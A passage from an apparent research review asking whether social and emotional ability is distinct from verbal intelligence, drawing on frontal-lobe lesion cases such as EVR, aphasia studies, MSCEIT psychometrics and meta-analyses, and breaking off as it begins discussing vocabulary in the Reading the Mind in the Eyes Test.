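EVR was a successful accountant with a wife and children. When he was 35, surgeons removed a benign tumour the size of a small orange from above his nasal cavities, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. Antonio Damasio's *A Modern Phineas Gage* (1994), a chapter of *Descartes' Error* in which EVR appears as "Elliot", places the worst of the damage in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Both sides were damaged, the right more than the left. The frontal areas that control speech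 and movement were intact.

EVR went back to work after three months, but he was late and disorganised, and several employers fired him (Loring and Meador, 2006, *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*). Damasio gives the example of sorting a client's papers. EVR might spend the whole day reading one of them, carefully and with full understanding, or spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort by date or by size. He put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. His wife left him, and he quickly married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, then divorced again. He refused to part with six broken fans, five broken television sets and his dead houseplants.

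Two years after the operation, EVR had a verbal IQ of 120, higher than about nine people in ten, and a nonverbal IQ of 108. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must discover a sorting rule and notice when the examiner changes it. Many patients with frontal damage keep using the old rule, but EVR completed all six stages in 70 cards. One clinic concluded that his problems were emotional and recommended psychotherapy, which failed. He was also refused disability payments because he seemed fit to work.

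EVR's case is strong evidence that IQ tests miss something people need to run their lives, but weaker evidence that the missing thing is social skill. His manners and temper remained appropriate, and Damasio found him charming, well informed and quietly funny. Many of his failures had nothing to do with other people, since he sorted papers and shopped for small items as badly as he chose business partners. He had lost the ability to make choices and carry out a plan, which his marriages and partnerships needed as much as his office work did.

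### Saver and Damasio's five tasks

One possible explanation was that EVR had forgotten how people are supposed to treat one another. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested this with five tasks in a 1991 study. In one, EVR suggested how someone who has broken a spouse's flower pot could keep the spouse from getting angry, and he thought of as many relevant solutions as the comparison group. In another, he described what might happen after a bank teller hands over too much money, and he mentioned consequences more often than other people did. He could also explain how a newcomer to a neighbourhood might make good friends.

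EVR scored normally on the fourth task, Cartoon Predictions, a test from Guilford's project. The last task was an interview about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life. EVR's answers put him between the level most middle-class American men reach and the one above it. At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, he smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

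Damasio points out several ways these tasks differed from ordinary life. Four of the five did not require EVR to choose what to do. Nobody reacted to his suggestions, whereas a real spouse would have answered back and changed the problem. The tasks also compressed events that would take days or weeks, and described nearly everything in words. A persuader faces the difficulties that the tasks left out, because each reply from the listener changes what the persuader should say next.

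Damasio suspected that EVR's trouble was emotional. EVR described the ruin of his life without sign of distress. After looking at pictures of burning houses and gory accidents, he said such things no longer moved him as they once had. On Damasio's account, feelings mark some options as better than others, and without them EVR's choices all looked alike. Damasio found the same combination of flat emotion and poor decisions in all twelve patients with similar damage he had studied by 1994.

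EVR's case therefore shows that someone can know how to deal with people without doing it well. The case is less useful for telling whether he lacked the ability or the motive. A man who feels little about any outcome might fail to act on what he knows because he cannot choose, or because he doesn't care enough about the result.

### Groups of patients

Other patients have done worse than EVR on tests of social understanding. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) covers 29 people with frontal damage, most of whom had shrapnel or missile wounds from the Vietnam War. Twenty had ventromedial damage, and nine had damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. They and 23 healthy volunteers of similar age and education took a shortened, 37-item version of the four Guilford tests. Guessing would have earned about 11 points. The volunteers averaged 24.6,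 patients with ventromedial damage on one side 20.6, and those with ventromedial damage on both sides 17.8.

The nine patients with damage elsewhere did not score significantly below the volunteers, but this is weak evidence that their social understanding was normal. Even the four-point gap between the volunteers and the ten patients with one-sided ventromedial damage was not statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate deficit in a group of nine.

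The ventromedial patients had trouble with two subtests, matching expressions and filling gaps in comic strips. They did not differ significantly from the volunteers on Cartoon Predictions, the only one of the four that Saver and Damasio gave EVR, or on Social Translations, which presents its problems in words. One suggestion in the 2005 study is that patients used verbal strategies to compensate. EVR might have done the same, in which case mostly verbal tasks could have missed a gap in his social knowledge. But the pattern across subtests is weak evidence for this, because the picture tests are unreliable even at full length. Such noise usually hides differences between groups, so the patients' overall deficit is easier to trust than the pattern.

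*Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews many other tests. Patients with this damage reliably miss the embarrassment when someone in a story makes a faux pas. In several studies, they could work out what one person thinks another believes about a neutral event, but not what one person thinks another feels. They also look at people's eyes less than others do, and they recognise emotions better when an experimenter tells them to look there. Some patients may therefore still be able to read faces but no longer do so unprompted, and an examiner's instructions would hide this problem.

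Only one of the studies in that review had patients meet a stranger, who was secretly working with the researchers. The patients used inappropriate nicknames, held eye contact for too long and revealed very private matters, such as guilt about cheating on a wife. Meeting a stranger tests social skill more directly than any test with cartoons. But the study had only five patients, all with traumatic injuries, and Schneider and Koenigs warn that such injuries tend to cause widespread damage beyond the area of interest.

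In 2003, Reuven Bar-On and colleagues compared two groups of patients with brain damage. Twelve had damage to the ventromedial cortex, right amygdala or right insula, which are all involved in emotion, and eleven had damage elsewhere. The twelve had normal IQs but functioned worse socially, made poorer decisions in a gambling game and scored lower on a questionnaire Bar-On had designed to measure emotional and social intelligence. The questionnaire result adds little, because it relies on self-ratings and such patients often lack insight into their own behaviour. The result for social functioning is more useful, because it links poor functioning to damage in particular places rather than to brain damage in general.

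### Damage in infancy

EVR had 35 years to learn how people behave before the damage. Researchers at the University of Iowa wanted to know what happens when the damage comes before that learning. In 1999 they described two adults who had suffered such damage as infants. A vehicle ran over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a tumour from the man's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. Both seemed to recover well and grew up in stable middle-class homes with well-adjusted siblings.

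These two patients behaved worse than EVR. According to Loring and Meador, the woman stole from her family and from shops, attacked people and was insensitive to her baby's needs. The man lied often, usually for no clear reason, and threatened people. Neither could keep a job. Both had average verbal reasoning and did adequately in reading and spelling, but unlike EVR they failed the social tasks. They thought of few ways to resolve a conflict, and they approached moral dilemmas mainly by asking how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds tend to do. They had probably never acquired the social knowledge that EVR could still recite.

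Two cases could be a coincidence. *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) covers all seven patients in the Iowa registry whose damage occurred before about age five and was largely confined to the prefrontal cortex. Six had severe social impairments, and five of those six had generally normal intellect. The seventh had no significant problems. None of the seven comparison patients, whose childhood damage was outside the frontal lobes, had both poor social function and normal intellect. One weakness is that the psychologist who rated the patients' behaviour knew the purpose of the study.

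Anderson and colleagues modelled their study on the case of J.P., which Spafford Ackerly and Arthur Benton described in 1948. His right frontal lobe was missing or severely shrunken. As a boy he had elaborate manners, especially with adults, but other children strongly disliked him. He had average intelligence, but he stole cars for joyrides and never held a job for more than a few months. He had learned polite phrases but not how to get along with people, which is close to the contrast between verbal and social ability that the debate is about.

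These patients are the best evidence that the two abilities can be acquired separately, since they did not learn how to treat people despite normal verbal intelligence and a good home. But what they lacked may not have been specifically social. The woman in the 1999 study did not respond to punishment from the age of three, and J.P. kept wandering miles from home despite whippings. Children who don't mind the consequences of their actions will learn less from an ordinary upbringing, however well they understand what their parents tell them. The two patients in the 1999 study also did badly on a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs, so their difficulties with planning were not limited to social situations.

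### Whether intelligence was really spared

The Wechsler scale, the IQ test that EVR took, relies heavily on stored knowledge, such as vocabulary and general information. People can keep this knowledge after a brain injury even if they now find it hard to solve unfamiliar problems. In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995) tested patients with frontal lobe damage who had superior Wechsler IQs. The patients scored 20 to 60 points lower on standard tests of fluid intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability most closely related to *g*, so such patients may have lost much of their general intelligence without their IQ scores showing it.

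If that is correct, the patients would still have good verbal scores and poor social judgment, but the cause would be a loss of general reasoning ability, which people need for social problems as well as for puzzles. There would be no reason to suppose that a separate social mechanism had failed.

*Assessing the elusive cognitive deficits associated with ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Cato, Delis and colleagues, 2004) describes C.D., a patient whose case shows how a standard examination can miss a problem. He had an exemplary academic and military record until a head injury at 26, after which his work and social life declined dramatically. His verbal IQ was 119, but he was markedly impaired on newer tests that counted his errors during complicated tasks, because he sacrificed accuracy for speed. Someone that impulsive would make mistakes with paperwork as well as with people.

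Other studies have found a smaller loss of fluid intelligence, or none. In *Is the prefrontal cortex important for fluid intelligence?*, Tranel, Manzel and Anderson (2008) gave a test of completing visual patterns to 80 patients with prefrontal damage and 80 with damage elsewhere in the brain. The two groups did equally well, and so did the subgroup with ventromedial damage. Tranel and colleagues concede that the test may be a poor measure of fluid intelligence. Because both groups had brain damage, the comparison also cannot show that either did as well as it would have before injury.

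*The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* found a difference of 0.46 standard deviations in fluid intelligence, about 7 IQ points, between frontal patients and healthy people. *Cognitive estimation* found no significant difference in fluid intelligence between frontal patients, patients with damage further back and healthy people. Large losses like those Duncan and colleagues found are therefore probably not typical of frontal damage, though they could explain some of the most striking cases.

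Researchers can test the objection more directly by comparing patients with healthy people who have the same fluid intelligence. If the patients still do worse on a social test, reduced fluid intelligence cannot be the whole explanation. Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, made this comparison using puzzles of geometrical figures to measure fluid intelligence. Among the 41 patients with frontal lobe damage who had card-sorting results, fluid intelligence entirely explained the poor scores. A second experiment, with 21 patients, included a test of recognising faux pas, and fluid intelligence did not fully explain the patients' deficit on it.

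This answers part of the objection, since the patients' trouble with faux pas was more than a general loss of reasoning. But fluid intelligence also did not fully explain their poor performance at interpreting proverbs and on the Hotel Task, in which people divide their time among several jobs, so the unexplained deficits were not purely social. Only three of the 21 patients had damage mainly in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, the area at issue in EVR's case. And controlling for an ability with an imperfect test removes only part of its effect, as Westfall and Yarkoni's ice cream example illustrates.

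The same team has since repeated the analysis with other groups of patients. In *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis*, the deficit on the faux pas test again remained significant after adjustment for fluid intelligence, while the deficits on standard tests of planning and mental control did not. The result in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in euthymic Bipolar Disorder* is less clear. If there were no true difference between patients and healthy people, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance in about 1 in 500 studies before adjustment and about 1 in 18 after it.

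The location of the damage does not cleanly separate the two abilities either. Roca and colleagues linked the remaining deficits to damage in the right anterior frontal cortex. A later study, reported in Neuroscience News's *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*, found that poor fluid intelligence was largely confined to patients with right frontal damage. A single injury to the right frontal region could therefore easily impair both abilities.

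In 2014, Aron Barbey, Roberto Colom and Jordan Grafman mapped the brain injuries of 152 patients against their scores on an ability test of emotional intelligence. Patients with higher general intelligence scored higher, and personality also predicted the scores. Understanding emotions, at least as this test measures it, depended partly on the same network of frontal, temporal and parietal regions as general intelligence. The result has less bearing on social skill, because a patient like EVR could give good answers and still behave badly.

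### Aphasia and right-hemisphere damage

Brain damage can also have the opposite effect, impairing language but sparing social understanding. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. He could hardly produce or understand a sentence, but he passed tests of theory of mind. For example, he could indicate what someone who had not looked inside a container would wrongly expect to find in it. He therefore worked out other people's beliefs without relying on sentences he could speak or understand.

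He had used language normally for years before his illness, so the case doesn't show that people can acquire theory of mind without language. There is some evidence that they need language to acquire it. Candida Peterson and Siegal reported in 1995 that many deaf children from hearing families failed theory-of-mind tests at ages when hearing children pass easily, and suggested that the deaf children had missed early conversations about what people think. Together with the Iowa cases, this suggests that language helps children learn about other minds but is not enough by itself.

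Some people with right-hemisphere damage have the opposite problem to Varley and Siegal's patient. They speak fluently but miss what others mean. In 1983, Hiram Brownell and colleagues asked such patients to choose endings for jokes. The patients knew that a punchline should be surprising, but they often picked surprising endings that made no sense. In 1987, Nancy Foldi found that right-hemisphere patients tended to take indirect commands, such as hints that someone should do something, literally. Patients with aphasia from left-hemisphere damage usually preferred the intended meaning, even though their language was much worse.

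*Selective Metaphor Impairments After Left, Not Right, Hemisphere Injury* links trouble with metaphors to left-hemisphere damage, although metaphors also require a listener to go beyond the literal meaning. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that the left hemisphere handles words and the right handles people. Jokes, too, require reasoning and memory as well as social understanding, since the listener has to revise an interpretation and fit the ending to the beginning.

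### How far the dissociations go

EVR and Varley and Siegal's aphasic patient do not form a double dissociation, because both did well on tests of social understanding. EVR failed at managing his life, so his case separates social knowledge from conduct, while the aphasic man's separates social understanding from grammar. Foldi's comparison comes closer to a double dissociation. The right-hemisphere patients tended to miss what indirect commands meant, while the patients with aphasia usually understood them despite having worse language.

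Even that comparison involves language rather than verbal intelligence. Someone with aphasia may be unable to understand a sentence but still reason well, so a very low verbal test score would not mean the same thing as it does in a healthy person. These patients therefore don't show that a healthy person with a poor vocabulary and weak verbal reasoning would understand people just as well. The safer conclusion is that producing and understanding sentences, understanding other minds and acting sensibly depend on at least partly different processes in the adult brain.

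The evidence also comes from patients who were struggling. EVR saw Damasio because his life had collapsed, and a frontal patient who was doing well would have had less reason to see a specialist. Loring and Meador describe a patient who did well, K.M., whose surgeon removed about a third of the mass of his frontal lobes to treat epilepsy. Before the operation, K.M. had been violent and enjoyed frightening his neighbours. Six years later, he was one of the more popular people in his village. The tissue the surgeon removed was already diseased, which may explain why K.M. improved while EVR declined. Still, his case shows extensive frontal damage does not always ruin a person's social life.

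Researchers have since applied the logic of these studies to language models by switching off some of their units. Both kinds of study can only separate abilities that someone has chosen to test, and almost none of the patient studies tested persuasion. The closest evidence in EVR's record is an anecdote. He was considering a third marriage, to a socialite 14 years older than he was, and was trying to convince her to support a business that would drive wealthy people around the country in a motor home. Loring and Meador cite the plan as an example of poor social skill, but a bad plan doesn't show that he was unpersuasive.

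EVR might have been persuasive in a single conversation, since he was charming and could discuss politics and business intelligently. The group studies suggest that patients like him, who miss embarrassment, misread feelings and confide too much in strangers, might still deliver a good argument but would find it hard to adapt it to a particular listener. To test this, researchers could ask ventromedial patients and healthy people with the same verbal and fluid intelligence to persuade strangers who want different things. They could then compare how often each group succeeds with arguments that suit everyone and with arguments that have to fit the listener.

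## From 1990: emotional intelligence tests and general intelligence

In 1990 the American psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed that some people reason about emotions better than others, and that this skill is a kind of intelligence. They called it emotional intelligence and treated it as part of social intelligence. They argued that emotions carry information, as fear does about a threat, and that people who read this information correctly can think and act better. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) recall in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* that Salovey and Mayer admitted the skills they listed might not form a "coherent construct". Earlier tests of social intelligence had failed on that point, because they hardly correlated with one another.

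### Ability and trait measures

Researchers soon used the term "emotional intelligence" for both tested skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions (ability emotional intelligence) and people's own ratings of how they handle emotions (trait emotional intelligence). Some "mixed" measures combine the two or add qualities such as optimism and motivation.

Self-ratings of emotional intelligence barely correlate with scores on ability tests. Mayer and colleagues gave an ability test to 3,000 adults in the United States and Canada, who also rated themselves on 28 statements such as "I manage my emotions well". The correlation between the two was −.07. Both measures were reliable, at .88 for the test and .95 for the self-ratings, so measurement error can't explain the lack of a strong correlation. On average, people who considered themselves experts at reading others did no better on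 the test than people who didn't.

Self-ratings of emotional intelligence agree much better with personality questionnaires. Most personality research uses the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These traits correlate somewhat, and the general factor of personality is what they have in common. *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence* (Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues, 2017) combined 142 sets of data from 36,268 people. It found that the general factor correlated at about .85 with self-rated, or "trait", emotional intelligence (72% shared variance), but at only .28 with ability tests (8%).

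They interpret the general factor as effectiveness with people, and suggest that trait emotional intelligence may be the same thing. The factor could also partly reflect a habit of describing oneself favourably, which would raise scores on both kinds of questionnaire. Either way, ability tests are better evidence on whether social skill is separate from verbal intelligence. Most personality scores have low correlations with IQ, so a low correlation between trait emotional intelligence and IQ would show little.

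### How the MSCEIT works

The most widely used ability test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT, which dates from 2002. It has 141 items in eight tasks, two for each of four branches:

- Perceiving emotions: judging what a face expresses, or what feeling a landscape or abstract design conveys.
- Facilitating thought: deciding which mood would help with a given task, and matching emotions to physical sensations.
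- Understanding emotions: working out how feelings combine and how they change after an event.
- Managing emotions: judging which actions would produce a desired feeling in oneself or someone else.

In a sample item from the Understanding branch, Tom is anxious about his workload, and then his supervisor brings him another project. The test-taker chooses what Tom feels next from a list that includes overwhelmed, depressed and ashamed. To answer, the test-taker must know something about how people react to pressure, but also how "overwhelmed" differs in meaning from "depressed".

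Mayer and Salovey first argued that the right answer to such a question is whatever most people choose, since humans evolved to express and recognise emotions in common ways. Under this consensus scoring, an answer's score is the proportion of other test-takers who gave it. For the MSCEIT, they recommended using the proportion of experts who chose the answer instead. If 81% of the experts chose "overwhelmed", a test-taker who did the same would score 0.81.

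Consensus scoring penalises anyone who sees more than the majority does. If one person in twenty notices that a smile is strained and everyone else takes it for happiness, the observant person scores 0.05 and the others score 0.95. Expert scoring should help if experts notice more, but *Measuring Emotional Intelligence With the MSCEIT V2.0* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2003) found that 21 emotion researchers mostly chose the same answers as 2,112 ordinary test-takers. The researchers agreed with one another more closely than the test-takers did, especially where research on emotion gives a clear answer. This suggests that the answers aren't arbitrary, but the overlap between the two groups means that expert scoring did little to identify people with unusual insight. Moshe Zeidner and colleagues had already pointed out in 2001 that this kind of test measured low scorers fairly precisely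 and high scorers much less so.

Scores also partly reflected how people habitually use rating scales. In three of the four branches, test-takers rated things such as how much happiness a face shows, from none to a lot. Some people tend to choose the high end of a scale and others the low end.

### The 2025 revision

The MSCEIT 2 relies mostly on multiple choice and ranking, and its creators changed the standard for a correct answer. Mayer and colleagues gave eight psychologists who had published research on emotional abilities a manual for each branch, 12 to 22 pages long, summarising the findings on it. The psychologists marked every option in 159 items as deserving full, partial or no credit, discussed their disagreements, and dropped items for which they found no clear answer. The test's creators call this "veridical" scoring. An answer now counts as correct because a panel that has consulted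 the research agrees on it, and a test-taker no longer loses points for a correct answer that other people miss.

This is closer to how intelligence tests work, and it partly answers the objection that a face or a gesture in isolation has no single correct reading. But the panel did this by removing the ambiguous cases, which someone trying to persuade a stranger can't do. The final version, with 83 scored items, is also still less precise for people with high ability. The 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way at a score of 85 and about 15 at a score of 130.

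Some branches are more closely related than others. In the normative sample of 3,000, the factors for Understanding and Managing correlated at .91, so people who can work out what others feel also tend to know what would make them feel better. Perceiving correlated with the other three at only .52 to .57, so recognising an emotion in a face or posture seems to be partly separate from reasoning about it.

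The revision may also have made the test more verbal. When Mayer and colleagues gave both versions to 221 people, the overall score on the new one correlated at .91 with the old Understanding branch and at only .38 with the old Perceiving branch, after corrections for measurement error and the narrow range of scores. The new test thus ranks people much as the old Understanding questions did. None of the five studies behind the revision included a vocabulary test, so they don't show whether the new version depends more on verbal ability.

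### A group factor under *g*

If emotional intelligence is an intelligence, it should have a place among the other mental abilities. Carolyn MacCann and colleagues tested this in *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (2014). They gave 688 college students the original MSCEIT and 15 cognitive tests, three for each of five group factors. The verbal tests covered vocabulary, analogies and sentence completion. The others measured fluid reasoning, mathematics, visual processing, and how well students could retrieve words from memory, such as words with a given ending.

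MacCann and colleagues then fitted single-factor, correlated-factors, hierarchical and bifactor models to the scores. Two fit adequately. The correlated-factors model has five cognitive factors and three emotional ones, for perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, all separate but related. The hierarchical model makes emotional intelligence a group factor under *g*, alongside the five cognitive factors. This result supports treating emotional intelligence as a group factor, though it doesn't rule out the correlated-factors model. In the hierarchical model, emotional intelligence had a loading on *g*, or correlation with it, of about .80, so the two shared about 64% of their variance. The other 36% of the emotional factor's variance was independent of *g*.

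On this evidence, emotional intelligence is distinct from verbal intelligence in roughly the way that verbal intelligence is from mathematical ability. All three are group factors that depend heavily on general intelligence (*g*). A person can still be much better at one than another, but the evidence doesn't suggest that emotional intelligence developed independently of *g*.

### Why single tests correlate less

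The loading of .80 is much higher than the correlations between individual emotional and cognitive tests, which mostly run from about .20 to .35, because a factor represents only what several tests have in common. A score on one test also includes error and whatever is specific to that test, such as familiarity with photographs of faces or a habit of giving high ratings.

In a hierarchical model, the expected correlation between two tests is the product of the loadings that connect them. Suppose an emotional test loads at .60 on the emotional factor, which loads at .80 on *g*. Suppose also that the verbal factor loads at .85 on *g* and a vocabulary test loads at .70 on the verbal factor. The two tests should then correlate at

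.60 × .80 × .85 × .70 ≈ .29

The emotional test and the vocabulary test correlate at .29, so they share only about 8% of their variance, and a person's vocabulary score alone doesn't predict their emotional test score well. The factors behind the tests correlate at .80 × .85 = .68, so the underlying abilities are more closely related than the test scores.

Measurement error explains only part of the gap, because correlations between emotional and cognitive tests stay low after correction for it. Much of what emotional tests measure reliably must therefore be specific to each kind of test. The emotional factor may also be narrower than its name suggests. When Mayer and colleagues first fitted a hierarchical model to the MSCEIT 2, the estimated loading of the Understanding branch on overall emotional intelligence was 1.0, so they could not distinguish the two. If the same was roughly true of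 MacCann's students, the .80 reflects how far *g* is involved in reasoning about emotions more than how far it is involved in recognising them.

### People and things

MacCann and colleagues used one emotional intelligence test and one group of students. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021) combined 2,322 correlations from 87 studies with 24,627 participants. The studies range from social intelligence research in the 1930s to emotional intelligence research published in 2020. Bryan and Mayer sorted the tests into three classes. People-centred tests cover emotional intelligence, social intelligence and "personal intelligence", the ability to understand personality in oneself and others. Thing-centred tests involve numbers, shapes and abstract patterns. Mixed tests fall between the two and include vocabulary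 and general knowledge, reading and writing, and retrieval from long-term memory.

After correction for measurement error, people-centred tests correlated at .43 with one another, .36 with mixed tests and .29 with thing-centred tests. This pattern is consistent with reasoning about people being a partly separate group of abilities. But the group is loose compared with thing-centred tests, which correlated with one another at .74.

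*A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* (Bryan and Mayer, 2020) found that group factors such as verbal knowledge, quantitative reasoning and spatial reasoning correlate at .52 to .66 on average, depending on the method of estimation. By that standard, people-centred abilities look more separate from the rest of intelligence than its other parts are from each other. Part of the difference arises because factor models give higher estimates than correlations between single tests, for the reason just given. The 2021 data allow a fairer comparison. In those data, thing-centred and mixed tests correlated at .43, and people-centred and mixed tests at .36. Tests about people are therefore only slightly less related to verbal ability than tests of mathematics and spatial reasoning are.

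Results for emotional and social intelligence tests differ, as the corrected correlations from the 2021 study show.

| Correlation with | Emotional intelligence tests | Social intelligence tests |
|---|---|---|
| Other tests of the same kind | .50 | .33 |
| Vocabulary and general knowledge | .35 | .38 |
| Fluid intelligence | .29 | .30 |
| Quantitative knowledge | .24 | .22 |
| Visuospatial processing | .17 | .29 |

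Emotional intelligence tests correlate more strongly with one another than with any kind of cognitive test in the table, so they seem to measure something in common. Social intelligence tests correlate slightly more strongly with vocabulary and knowledge than with one another, which is close to what Keating found in 1978. Emotional and social intelligence tests correlate at just .23. The evidence for a coherent ability to reason about people therefore comes mostly from emotional intelligence tests. Personal intelligence tests may belong with them, since the two correlated at .70, but that figure is based on three correlations from 352 people.

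Bryan and Mayer acknowledge that verbal tests may fall in the middle simply because people need words to understand and answer questions of every kind. Fifty-eight of the 87 studies used university students, and the corrections did not account for these students' narrow range of ability, so correlations between emotional and cognitive tests could be higher in the general population.

### Verbal and nonverbal intelligence

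If emotional intelligence tests mainly measured vocabulary, they should correlate more strongly with verbal than with nonverbal intelligence. Dejun Tony Kong separated the two in a 2014 meta-analysis of the MSCEIT and its predecessor, and later reviewers have done the same. In the table above, the correlation is .35 with vocabulary and knowledge and .29 with fluid intelligence, a small difference with overlapping margins of error. Bryan and Mayer also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which total emotional intelligence correlated less with verbal knowledge (.26) than with fluid intelligence (.33). The overlap between emotional intelligence tests and intelligence therefore seems to come mostly from *g*. A large vocabulary seems to give little extra advantage on average, though individual branches and tests can still depend heavily on words.

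Tests of emotion recognition require less reasoning, since people only name the feeling in a face, voice or posture. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Emotion Recognition Ability and Intelligence* (2019), Katja Schlegel and colleagues combined 471 correlations from 133 samples and found an average correlation of .19 between emotion recognition and intelligence. The correlation was about the same for verbal knowledge, fluid reasoning, spatial ability and memory. Correlations were higher for more reliable tests, so measurement error explains part of the low average, but probably not much of it. If we assume reliabilities of .73 for the emotion tests (the average in Bryan and Mayer's data) and .90 for the intelligence tests, Spearman's correction raises .19 only to about .23.

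Correlations were also higher for tests that presented face, voice and body together than for tests that used still photographs, even though richer material might seem less like an IQ test. People may need some general ability to combine several cues at once, as they must in conversation. But averages over many tests can hide problems with individual tests. For example, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which uses still photographs, has answer choices with difficult vocabulary.

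Emotion recognition is also distinct from emotional reasoning. Bryan and Mayer found that recognition tests correlated with one another at .57 and broader emotional intelligence tests correlated with one another at .52, but the correlation between the two groups was only .33. A person may quickly notice that a listener is annoyed without knowing what to do about it, or the reverse.

### What emotional intelligence adds to predictions

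John Antonakis, a leadership researcher at the University of Lausanne and a persistent critic of emotional intelligence, argued in 2004 that it would not predict how well people lead once researchers had accounted for IQ and the Big Five. Intelligence and personality predict leadership to some extent, so a test that overlaps with both will correlate with leadership even if it measures nothing else. Antonakis therefore wants researchers to control for both and to allow for measurement error when they do, as Westfall and Yarkoni also recommend.

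Peter Harms and Marcus Credé examined another weakness of leadership studies in a 2010 meta-analysis. Ratings of a leader's emotional intelligence and of how inspiring the leader was correlated at .59 when the same person gave both, but at .12 when they came from different sources. Most of the apparent relation therefore came from raters' general opinion of the leader.

Results for job performance also support Antonakis. Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman estimated in 2010 that ability tests of emotional intelligence added only 0.2% to the variance in job performance explained by cognitive ability and the Big Five together. Mixed questionnaires added about 14%. But in 2015 Joseph, Newman and two colleagues found that the questionnaires' contribution disappeared when they also controlled for ability emotional intelligence, people's confidence in their own abilities and how well they thought they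 did their jobs. The questionnaires had predicted performance because they measured several known predictors under a new name, an example of the jangle fallacy.

Defenders reply that the value of emotional intelligence depends on the outcome being predicted. Joseph and Newman found that it predicted better performance in jobs that require people to manage the feelings they show, such as nursing and retail, and worse performance in other jobs. In a 2020 meta-analysis of more than 42,000 students, MacCann and colleagues found that ability tests of emotional intelligence explained 1.7% of the variance in academic performance beyond what intelligence and the Big Five explained. The Understanding and Managing branches added 3.9% and 3.6% when analysed separately. These gains are real but small, and high grades are weak evidence of skill with people.

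A small gain in prediction also doesn't show that there is no separate emotional ability. If MacCann's 2014 model is right, controlling for *g* removes about 64% of the variance in the emotional factor. It would also leave verbal ability with only its specific part to contribute. Antonakis's argument is strong when applied to an employer who already uses an intelligence test and a personality questionnaire. It is weaker against the claim that emotional intelligence is a group factor, because a factor can exist without improving predictions of broad outcomes such as job performance.

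The largest summary so far is more favourable, but it addresses a different question. *Robust associations of emotional intelligence with human flourishing* (Robinson and Zell, 2026) combined 62 meta-analyses covering over 3,000 studies and a million people. Emotional intelligence correlated at .28 (95% confidence interval .25 to .31) with "flourishing", a broad category that includes mental health, good relationships and success at work. *Massive review confirms the connection between emotional intelligence and human flourishing* (Petrova, 2026) reports that this correlation is at least as strong as flourishing's correlation with any of the Big Five personality traits.

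The .28 is a plain correlation, so it doesn't show what would remain after controlling for intelligence and personality. Robinson and Zell count cognitive ability among the outcomes, so overlap with IQ, which Antonakis objects to, contributes to the favourable result. The correlation was highest for self-ratings, especially when people also rated their own flourishing, and Petrova reports that it shrank considerably when one of the two measures was objective. *Robinson Publishes Work on Emotional Intelligence* (2026), from the authors' own university, UNCG, blurs the distinction between self-ratings and ability tests. It describes the finding as showing that people who reason better about emotions are more fulfilled, but ability tests, which measure such reasoning, had the weaker relation.

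Robinson and Zell also point out that language models now do at least as well as people on these tests, which adds to an existing doubt about whether written tests measure practical skill or only reading comprehension. Even on the items about managing emotions, people only have to recognise an effective response that someone else has written. In a real quarrel, they would have to think of the response themselves and say it in a way the other person accepts.

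## From 1997: vocabulary in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes Test, seems to avoid most of the reading that emotional intelligence tests require. People look at a photograph of someone's eyes and pick the word that best describes what that person is thinking or feeling. The Cambridge psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues introduced the test in 1997 to detect mild social difficulties in autistic adults of normal intelligence. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,500 studies have used the test, including some that try to predict how well teams work together.

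### The photographs and the words

The first version had 25 photographs, each with two words of opposite meaning, such as "sympathetic" and "unsympathetic". It was so easy that it could not separate good performers from very good ones. Women in the general population averaged 21.8 out of 25, while someone could score as high as 16 by lucky guessing. *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test Revised Version* (Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues, 2001) has 36 photographs, each with four words. It leaves out basic emotions such as happiness and anger, and its wrong answers have much the same emotional tone as the right one. In one item, the answer is "serious" and the alternatives are "ashamed", "alarmed" and "bewildered".

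These changes solved the problem of high scores but made the words harder. Baron-Cohen and colleagues therefore added a glossary, which defines each word and uses it in a sentence. For example, it defines "pensive" as "thinking about something slightly worrying" and gives a sentence about a woman on her way to meet her boyfriend's parents.

The photographs came from magazines, so nobody knows what the people in them were feeling. Baron-Cohen and colleagues wrote the answers themselves, tested them on small groups of judges and then gave 40 items to 225 people. They kept the 36 items for which at least half of these people chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose any one of the others. A correct answer is therefore the one that most people in that British sample chose, much as in the consensus scoring of early emotional intelligence tests.

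The test also covers only the first step of theory of mind. Someone might recognise compassion in a woman's eyes without having to work out whom she feels sorry for or why.

### How an unfamiliar word costs a point

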